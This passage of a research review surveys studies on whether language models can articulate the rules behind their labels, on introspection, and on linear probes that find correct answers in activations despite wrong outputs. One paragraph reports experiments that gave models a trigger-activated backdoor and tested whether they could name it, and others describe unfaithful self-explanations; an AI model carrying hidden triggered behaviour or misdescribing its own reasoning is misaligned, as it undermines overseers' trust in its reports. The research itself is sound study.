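| Ada | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |

Each row covers the three rules that its model applied best to ordinary strings, so the rules may differ between rows. The last column is based on 96 answers per model, from 32 prompts for each rule. GPT-4 wrote the correct rule 69 times, GPT-3 seven times and Curie once.

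GPT-3 and GPT-4 differed by only about three points at labelling altered strings, but by 65 points at writing the rule. Their training may explain part of the 65-point gap. GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions, whereas this version of GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. A base model may be able to state a rule but still fail to do so when asked.

Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means training it further on a small set of examples. After training on both ordinary and altered strings, it labelled over 90% of each correctly for ten of the rules. When asked to write the rule in 200 cases, it got none right. For each rule, the researchers then trained it again on correct explanations of the other rules. Its score on the rule they had left out rose above zero for only three of the ten, and above 15% for only one.

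Many of the wrong answers were near misses. When the rule was that the input contains "broke", the model answered that "broke" is in position 4 and not capitalised. When the rule was that the string ends in "sharp", it answered that the string contains "sharp" and a noun. Both answers have the right word but the wrong condition. When the rule was that "throw" appears at least three times, the model wrote, "Repeats the word 'throw' and contains the word 'throw'." This is the wording of a different rule in the training set, which requires one word to be repeated and a second word to appear. The model seems to have filled in that template with the only word it had identified.

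The multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret. Before any training on explanations, the fine-tuned GPT-3 chose the correct description 84% of the time when the rule was that two words both appear, but only 8% of the time when the rule was that the string does not start with a given word. Random guessing would score 50%. A score of 8% means that the model distinguished the two descriptions but nearly always chose the wrong one, possibly because of their wording.

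GPT-3 also may not have learned the intended rules. In a further check, the researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training and then tested the model on it. When they left out Markdown formatting, the model scored above 90% on only three of the ten rules. When they left out inserted spaces, it did so on six. The marking partly allowed for this by counting an unexpected rule as correct if it described the model's behaviour. The near misses don't meet that standard. A model that needed "broke" to be in fourth place would mislabel strings with the word elsewhere, but GPT-3 had labelled every test string for that kind of rule correctly before it learned to write explanations.

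### Newer models, and labels that rest on no rule

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with a text game. The player reads accounts of which weapon defeated each guardian in past battles and has to work out which weapon will defeat a new guardian. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines the weapon's colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. Other versions hide a step instead, such as a ritual the player must perform before or after buying the weapon. In a separate prompt, the model reads the accounts and states the rule, and another model scores the statement from 0 to 2.

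Players can try again after a mistake, so the researchers gave less credit for later successes. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Efficiency is 1 for a game won on the first attempt and 0 for a game won on the last. With nine options, a game won on the third attempt scores 0.25. The final score is the average efficiency of the games won multiplied by the share of games won.

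The six models included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Across 48 combinations of model and task, better rule statements tended to go with better game scores, but the correlation was only 0.54. In a cluster of cases, most visibly for Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rule statements scored close to zero while the game scores varied widely. Among the human participants the correlation was 0.85, and people who missed the rule generally played badly, but there were only seven participants. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash are lighter models in their families, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

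A model can also win without having a rule to state. If the accounts mention only four weapons and the right one is among them, picking one of the four at random will succeed a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues calculated this chance for different numbers of accounts. On one task, the game score rose and fell with this chance, which suggests that the models were copying weapons they had seen. On several others, the score rose until the accounts contained enough information to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were working out the rule.

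*MIRAGE* (2024) found that models needed fewer observations to answer a new case correctly than to state the correct rule. They tended to reason from the observed cases most similar to the new one, which is something between copying and following a rule. If a model picks a weapon because the new guardian resembles one it has read about, any general rule it offers is a false self-explanation. The true explanation would be that the two guardians are alike, but a grader looking for the rule would give that answer no credit.

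*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the same possibility for concepts defined by logical rules. Some models learned these concepts about as well as people did, but the paper says they may be computing a complicated function that approximates the rule. It also says models might use a logical rule without being able to state it, and cites the psychologist Arthur Reber for evidence that people do this.

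In Reber's experiments, which began in the 1960s, people memorised strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They did clearly better than chance but could not say what the rules were. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this result. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, and these marks accounted well for their judgements. On this view, people had learned which fragments were typical, such as certain pairs of letters, and could report them, but they couldn't state Reber's rules because they weren't using them. Language models may get low rule scores for the same reason.

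### Noticing a flaw without naming it

Identifying the model's rule is less of a problem if the researcher asks for the reason behind one verdict. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary was flawed, and write a critique naming a flaw. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A model that recognises this summary as flawed but cannot name the flaw would have knowledge that it fails to put into words.

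It is difficult to compare a yes-or-no verdict with a written critique directly. Saunders and colleagues therefore used each to choose between two answers to the same question. In one condition, they kept the answer that the model itself judged less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. The gap between discriminating and critiquing is the difference in quality between the answers that the two methods select:

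gap = quality when verdicts choose − quality when critiques choose

A positive gap means that the model's verdicts were more useful than its critiques. The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading comprehension test. For summaries, the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved. The same model had learned both to judge and to critique, so the gap does not come from comparing two models of different ability.

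A positive gap doesn't necessarily measure knowledge that a model can't articulate, because the model's verdict may not depend on a flaw at all. As the paper notes, a model might recognise a summary writer's style and have learned that this person's summaries are often flawed. It would then choose well without having detected a flaw in this particular summary.

A negative gap is more surprising, because a model can hardly articulate more than it knows. The reason may be that a checker tests the critiques. Suppose a model flags one digit in each of two sums as a possible error, and only one of the sums is actually wrong. The checker dismisses the false alarm and confirms the real error, so the critiques lead to the right choice even if the model's own verdicts are no better than chance. A program did this checking for the arithmetic and the puzzles. Saunders and colleagues expect the advantage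 from checking to be small in large models, but it means that the gap could be zero or negative even if a model leaves much of its knowledge unstated.

For summaries, both methods of choosing were judged against an imperfect measure of quality. People found about 50% more flaws with the help of the model's critiques, so they must have missed many without it.

### Models that describe what training taught them

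Two later studies found that models can describe what they have learned from examples, although GPT-3's results could suggest that they can't. Owain Evans co-wrote the GPT-3 study and worked on both later ones.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on evidence scattered across training documents. In one experiment, each document gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code such as "City 50337". The models could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, with none of the documents in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, models trained only on input-output pairs from a function could write a definition of the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex structures.

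Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models including GPT-4o to behave in particular ways and then asked them about that behavior. One training set contained economic decisions in which the model always took the riskier option, but never described this as a policy. The resulting model described itself with words such as "bold". A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

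These models did worse when their behaviour depended on a hidden condition. Betley and colleagues gave some models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes detect that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not output the trigger.

These models were more capable than GPT-3 and had learned to answer questions in conversation, which could explain why they succeeded where it failed. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3 in the study by Sherburn and colleagues, which fits this explanation. But GPT-4o could not name its triggers, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

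The standard for a correct report also differed. "Bold" is a fair description of a model that takes risks, even though it leaves out how the model weighs a larger prize against a smaller chance of winning it. GPT-3, however, had to state the exact condition and got no credit for just noticing that "sharp" mattered. A trigger is also an exact condition, which may be why models that could report a general tendency failed to name one. The functions in *Connecting the Dots* are a partial exception because their definitions had to be exact, but many were simple arithmetic operations with a familiar written form.

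Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports of criteria more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as two flats, using random weights for attributes like natural light and quiet. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, though they could not have guessed them from common opinions about flats. Training the models to report their weights more accurately on some decisions also improved their reports on others. Similar training on explanations had barely helped GPT-3. The GPT-4o results make it less likely that models are inherently unable to report the criteria they apply, but GPT-3 and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters.

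All of these successes concern behaviour. A model that prefers quiet flats may report this preference by considering which flat it would choose, much as an observer would infer it from the model's choices. Such a report can be accurate without describing the computation behind those choices.

### A correct method that the model did not use

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 when it has to give the answer immediately. They trained a second network to approximate the activity of the model's perceptron layers with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

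The map shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers around 36 and around 60 activate a feature for a sum of about 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, much like a lookup in a memorised table. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two paths give the right answer.

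When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This correctly explains the method taught in schools, but it does not match the computation the researchers traced. The model carried nothing and got the tens digit from its estimate of the sum's size. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit.

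Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training rewarded it for predicting the next token. On text that contains sums, training rewarded any internal method that produced the right digits, and the model learned one that no textbook teaches. On text in which people explain sums, training rewarded phrases like "carried the 1", because people write them. In neither case did training reward the model for making its explanation match its own method.

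The model gave a false explanation even though the results of the original computation were still available to it at that point, in principle, through attention. The textbook account is what usually follows such a question, and the model can produce it without using those results. If it had written out the ones and the carry before giving the answer, the same explanation might have accurately described how it reached 95.

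The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. In a related example, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which it can do by adding 36 to 1959. The features for a 6 and a 9 are active here too. When the researchers replaced them with features for two 9s, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, so these features influence the last digit. Showing that the model doesn't carry is harder. The second network only approximates the model and leaves the attention layers unexplained, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They could have missed a carrying step, and ruling that out would require a much more complete account of the model.

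People also give textbook explanations of what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. When the researchers asked whether position had played a part, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on shared ideas about what normally causes it. As evidence, they showed that people who had only heard about a situation often gave the same reasons as those who had been in it.

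### Does a model know more about itself than an observer could?

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers provides a test for language models. If a model has privileged access to its own processing, it should be able to report things about itself that another model with the same outside information would get wrong. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 would fail this test, because anyone who knows how schools teach addition could have written it.

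In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) ran a test of this kind on 21 open models. They measured the probabilities that each model assigned to pieces of text, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should agree with its own probabilities more closely than with those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, even though the models often answered well.

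This result is evidence against introspection about grammar and word prediction in those models. It doesn't rule out introspection elsewhere, and a model could have access to some of its internal states but not to its output probabilities.

Jack Lindsey tested a different kind of access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's residual stream during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

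An observer who saw only the conversation could not have known which concept Lindsey had injected, so the model's report is better evidence of privileged access than an accurate description of its behaviour would be. A simpler explanation is that the injected pattern just made the model more likely to mention the concept. That would explain why the model named capital letters, but not so easily why it first said that it had noticed something unusual.

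Even so, the model missed most of the injections, although Lindsey chose their strength and location to give it the best chance. Detecting a single concept is also much easier than describing a method. To explain how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to report that one part of the computation estimated the size of the sum, another found the last digit, and the answer depended on both.

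## When the label is wrong, is the right one encoded inside the model?

A model's own account of how it reached a label is unreliable, so researchers often train probes on its activations instead. If a model labels a sonnet NO but a probe on its residual stream recovers the correct YES, the model may have computed the right label internally but failed to output it. Several groups report such gaps, which some describe as models knowing more than they say. The gap is large on some tasks, but the best-known figure falls by half when the probe and the model's answers are scored with the same metric.

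### How to probe a wrong answer

Suppose a model has judged whether each of 2,000 poems is a sonnet and got 600 of them wrong. An experimenter reruns the model on those 600 poems and records the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, after a chosen layer. This gives one vector of a few thousand numbers per poem, which she pairs with the correct label. She fits a linear probe to 480 of these pairs, tests it on the other 120, and repeats the procedure for other layers. If the probe does much better than chance on the held-out poems, the activations contain information about the right label even though the model gave the wrong one.

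*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates, a probe on its final layer picked the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

With only two possible labels, the right label is always the opposite of the model's answer when the model is wrong. A probe in this design could therefore score perfectly on the 120 held-out poems by detecting the answer the model is about to give and reversing it, without learning anything about sonnets. It is safer to train the probe on all 2,000 poems except a held-out set, then test it on the held-out poems that the model mislabelled. A probe that had only learned to detect the model's answer would get all of those wrong.

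A good score may still reflect what the probe learned and not what the model had worked out. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label, always the same one for the same word, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

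selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Selectivity guards against a probe with too much capacity, but not against surface cues that correlate with the label. If the sonnets in the collection use "thee" and "thou" more than the other poems, a probe can find most of them without any information about rhyme. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests. The researchers still found a signal after correcting for length. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes another precaution for questions about cause and effect, which is to keep each prompt and its reversed version together in either the training data or the test data.

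Even information that passes these checks may not affect the model's answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that carries a feature, removed that direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. A large drop in performance suggests that the model was using the feature. The result is harder to interpret when performance doesn't drop, because other directions may carry the same information. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that removing a single direction does not test necessity.

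### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the claim is the title of a paper by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction training, to predict whether the answer a model had just written was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for the instruction-trained Mistral had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. On Winobias, a test of gender bias, the AUCs were 0.92 and 0.59. For the instruction-trained Llama, the difference on trivia was small, 0.83 against 0.79.

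These probes detect errors, but knowing that an answer is wrong gives you the right one only when there are two options. Orgad and colleagues therefore also used the probes to compare answers to the same question. In some cases the probe scored the correct answer highest even though the model consistently generated a wrong one.

Probes trained on one task did not work on another unless the two required similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. But the probes would also fail this way if each had learned cues specific to its own dataset.

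Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into a definition. Take a question, such as who wrote a certain book, and collect many correct and incorrect answers to it. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

knowledge = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

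An external method for ranking answers can use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can also use the model's activations. Both are evaluated with the same measure, and a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

The researchers had Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answer about 1,700 questions 1,000 times. Their internal method, a linear probe, scored on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best external method, though the advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

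This is the best evidence for hidden knowledge in these models, because the probe was trained on questions about other facts. A probe can't learn who wrote one book from questions about other books, so that information has to come from the model. The comparison does favour the probe in one respect, because it was trained on about 2,000 questions while the external methods had no training.

A successful probe is weaker evidence that a model has classified an example than that it has recalled a fact. Nobody can deduce a novelist's name from a novel's title, but a probe could partly determine whether a poem is a sonnet from activations that record its length and line endings, even if the model itself had not classified the poem.

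### Writing the right answer back into the model

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) found the right answer in the model's activations and also changed the activations to make the model give it. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, they recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt and trained two linear probes on it. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

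The knowledge probe was far more accurate than the model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on the age questions in BBQ, a social bias test. It was only slightly more accurate on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of logic puzzles. On four of the five factual knowledge benchmarks, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the model's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with KAPPA, the correction method, applied at six layers.

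| Benchmark | Llama alone | Llama's knowledge probe | Llama with KAPPA | Qwen alone | Qwen's knowledge probe | Qwen with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 58.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 45.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 |

The bias test shows why a probe's large advantage over the model's own answers needn't mean that the model has hidden knowledge. For about half of the test's questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose this option in only 13 to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38 to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to give definite answers overrides what it has encoded. But the probe was trained on the correct answers, so it could have learned that "undetermined"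 is often right in this test. To choose that option more often, it would need the activations to encode only which option says "undetermined", not whether the text settles the particular question.

Qwen answered 91.6% of the GSM8K math questions correctly when it could respond freely, but 47.8% when it had to choose an option. A linear probe at the end of the prompt found the right answer 50.3% of the time. It should have scored far higher if the answers were already encoded there, so the model probably doesn't work out most of them until it writes out the steps. However, a linear probe could miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

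Park and colleagues compared the two probes' weights geometrically. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a subspace, a small set of directions within the residual stream. Multiplying an activation by the weights gives its coordinates in that subspace. A high coordinate for option B in the knowledge subspace means the probe favours B as the correct answer, and a high one in the prediction subspace means the model is likely to choose B.

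The researchers measured misalignment as the average angle between the subspaces, which is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. On the three benchmarks with the largest gaps, the angle rose from 60–80° in the middle layers to almost 90° in the later ones. Two random subspaces of this size are about 88.7° apart. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model tended to disagree more where the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, but the Qwen result was not statistically significant.

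Some of this correlation comes from the probes' training labels. When a model answers 90% of a benchmark correctly, the two probes train on almost identical labels and should end up with similar weights, whereas when it answers half correctly, their labels are quite different. The angle would therefore vary with the gap however the model organises information internally. Perpendicular weights also don't imply that the probes use unrelated information. On a second measure, the activations projected onto each subspace had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and random subspaces score up to about 0.2.

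KAPPA then realigns the coordinates. If h is the original activation, and W_know and W_pred hold the weights of the two probes, it finds the closest activation h′ that satisfies

W_predᵀ h′ = W_knowᵀ h

Apart from a constant term, the intervention replaces the prediction coordinates with the knowledge coordinates and changes nothing perpendicular to the prediction subspace. It raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 17 points, bringing it close to the knowledge probe's accuracy. Qwen's accuracy rose by about five points, a quarter of the gap to its probe's accuracy. A larger model, Qwen3 14B, rose from 71.6% to 77.7%, while its knowledge probe scored 85.8%.

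These gains show that the prediction subspace influences the answer, but not that the knowledge subspace does so in the unaltered model, because KAPPA itself copies its content into the prediction subspace. Coordinates that favour a wrong option might steer the model just as well. Inserting deliberately wrong answers would test this and separate the strength of the intervention from the quality of the knowledge it conveys.

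### The 53-point gap in clinical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much larger gap. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which physicians judged 144 to contain a hazard. The model's written replies flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1%. A probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. They subtract the first percentage from the second to get a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

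Unlike an AUC, a detection rate depends on the cut-off, so a model that ranked every case perfectly could still detect only 45% of hazards if the cut-off were too strict.

Accuracy allows a like-for-like comparison of the probe and the written replies. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly and the replies 70.3% (281 of 400), a gap of 26 points. Another option is to compare the share of hazards each detects at the same rate of false alarms. The replies wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases, so the probe's cut-off would be set to flag 40 of them too. Comparing AUCs would require a graded score from the model's output, such as its logit margin on a yes-or-no version of the question. Ideally the output would also benefit from the labelled cases, as the probe did, for instance by including a few of them in the prompt.

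The 45.1% detection rate is too low because the program that measured it searched the replies for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that said to contact the patient's healthcare provider. The prompt had told the model that it was assisting a care coordinator, so it naturally wrote about the patient in the third person. With a better program, the detection rate rose to 72.9%, which removes about half of the 79 apparent misses.

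The probe's score may be too high, because the cases came from two sources. One physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patient encounters, and 188 of those were harmless. A probe that only learned to tell invented cases from real messages would classify (132 + 188) / 400 = 80% correctly, more than the model's own replies did. The probe also had an AUC of 0.96 at the lowest layer tested, before the model had done much processing, so vocabulary and style could explain much of its score. Testing the probe separately on each source would show how much.

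*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida, 2026) compares the accuracy of probes with that of the models' written answers, using yes-or-no questions about images of documents, with equal numbers of each answer. For three models with 13 to 32 billion parameters, the best probe was more accurate than the written answers on all four tasks. The probes may still have relied on surface cues. In one question, the text in the image is "Spencerian" but the suggested reading is "Spencerlan". The false readings all come from another model's mistakes, and many aren't real words, so a probe could reject them without any information from the image.

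Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards. In Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, they changed the values of the concepts linked to each hazard. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the level typical of detected cases. They also steered Qwen at layer 22 (which they call activation patching) and at layer 23 by adding the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards to its residual stream. The table shows the best result for each method, with random concepts for comparison.

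| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| 20 hazard features set to typical level | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

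At strength 1, steering lost as many detections as it gained, and so did a random direction. The strongest setting had a net gain of 15 cases, but there was no comparison with a random direction. These counts also leave out new false alarms among the harmless cases. Those matter because a model that flagged every case would correct every miss and lose no detections.

Basu and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they interpret the results as a limit on what interpretability can do for error correction. About half of the misses counted for Qwen were correct replies that the phrase search failed to recognize, so an intervention had nothing to correct in them. The steering also used a different direction from the one the probe had found. The steering direction separated hazards the model flagged from hazards it missed, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating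 hazards from harmless cases was only 0.50 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The experiment therefore leaves open whether the hazard information itself affects the replies.

### Detecting an error without avoiding it

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested whether a clear internal signal predicts what a model does. Small Qwen and Llama models were given arithmetic problems of two to four steps in which the answer to an earlier step was sometimes wrong, for example one too high or ten times too large. A probe detected the planted error with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants. The same probe's score did not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

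The researchers ruled out some trivial explanations for the high detection score. The score stayed high on problems the probe had never seen, and a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUC above 0.91. But for Qwen2.5-3B, a probe given only the average of the token vectors from before the first layer also reached about 0.91. Much of the signal can evidently come from which numbers and units appear in the text, without the model checking any arithmetic.

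The probe's failure to predict spoiled answers is also limited evidence. The probe was trained to detect planted errors, and one trained on spoiled answers might predict them better. There were few spoiled answers to predict, because the models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems without a planted error, and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

In one intervention, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe detected an error. The probe then detected errors in 32 to 39% of cases, down from 96 to 100%, but without a matching rise in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern the probe detects isn't the immediate cause of the wrong answers, and they claim only that the information is decodable. The models would have failed most of these problems anyway, so removing the error could not have helped much.

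### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared the direction in the residual stream that indicates that a model needs a tool with the direction that indicates that it will call one. They asked two Qwen3 and two Llama models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on a question if any of its ten answers was wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA. The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they needed, on 26.5 to 54% of the arithmetic questions and 31 to 42% of the TruthfulQA questions.

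A linear probe predicted need fairly well on arithmetic and less well on TruthfulQA. Another predicted the call well on both. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was sometimes substantial in the middle layers, but it fell to near zero in the late layers at the last position of the prompt, which determines the next token. When Cheng and colleagues traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that in most mismatches the need probe was right and the model's action was wrong.

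They conclude that the models recognise their need for a tool but fail to act on it. But the near-zero similarity adds little to the behavioural result. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the arithmetic questions where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't, so no direction that predicts its calls could line up well with one that predicts its needs. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so two unrelated labels would produce a similarity near zero.

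The need probe also had the advantage of being trained on the researchers' definition of need, which the models never saw. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38% of the arithmetic questions and omitted necessary ones on 3.5%. It is reasonable to use a calculator for a sum one would probably get right, and doing so doesn't suggest that the model failed to act on what it knew. Longer arithmetic expressions also tend to be harder, so a probe may predict need from length even if the model hasn't assessed its own ability.

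Using the need probe to force or block calls reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic questions from 41.6% to 9.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37.8% to 14.8%. However, a program outside the model read the probe and made the decision, so the improvement doesn't show that the model itself could act on the signal. The evidence that the model can act on the call direction is stronger, because Cheng and colleagues could switch calls on and off by steering.

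### An internal verdict is not a criterion

The output-fault account predicts that probes will recover correct labels from activations on mislabelled examples. On several tasks they do, but separate representations would also allow this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that the model's output scores may contain the right label even when its top-scoring answer is wrong, so a probe that is more accurate than the final answer doesn't show that the information was lost before the output.

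If the memorised-text account were right, probes should have failed on such examples. Their successes therefore count against it as an account of why labels are wrong, but they don't show where the models' explanations come from. None of these studies had a model state the criteria it was supposed to be applying. Qwen could recite a correct textbook definition of a medical emergency from memory and separately develop an accurate internal signal for hazards from the wording of thousands of case reports, without either depending on the other.

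A probe for sonnets has the same limitation. It might recover the right verdict from activations that track fourteen lines and old-fashioned vocabulary, but not the rhyme scheme that the model includes in its definition. To test whether the verdict depends on the criteria in the definition, an experimenter would have to change one criterion at a time, for instance by breaking only the rhyme scheme, and check whether the internal verdict changes. She would also have to check whether the pattern behind the verdict is active when the model explains what a sonnet is, and whether it affects the explanation.

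## How much of the mismatch arises in reading off the answer?

When a probe finds the right label behind a wrong answer, the model may have lost that label anywhere between the probed layer and the printed word. The last step is easy to check without a probe because it only compares two scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) checked this step in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using a small model that answered YES to every question. One misplaced cut-off accounted for most of the gap between the model's answers and a probe's.

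### Ranking and threshold

The unembedding step scores each token with a weighted sum of h, the final vector at the last position of the prompt. The logit margin is the difference between two such scores, so it is also a weighted sum of h:

m = u · h

Here u is the weight vector for YES minus the weight vector for NO. If the answer must be one of these two tokens, the sign of m determines which, so anything the model has computed about an example can affect the label only through m.

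A margin can fail because it ranks the examples badly, or because it ranks them well but the decision threshold of zero is in the wrong place. Suppose a model has to say whether each of six poems is a sonnet and produces these margins, which are invented:

| | Margins |
|---|---|
| Three sonnets | 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 |
| Three other poems | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 |

Every sonnet scores higher than every poem that isn't a sonnet, so the AUC is 1. But all six margins are positive, so the model answers YES for all six poems and is right about only three. Subtracting 3.5 from each margin would make all six labels correct. The average margin is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so the average is about 3.2 standard deviations above the threshold of zero. Villuri and colleagues measure the offset in the same way.

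An offset like this could make a model call every poem a sonnet even if it can define sonnets perfectly, because writing a definition doesn't involve choosing between YES and NO.

### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Each prompt in the experiment listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked the model to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, which usually reversed a statement's polarity, for example by adding "not".

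Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, answered YES every time. The table compares it with two larger models of the same family.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
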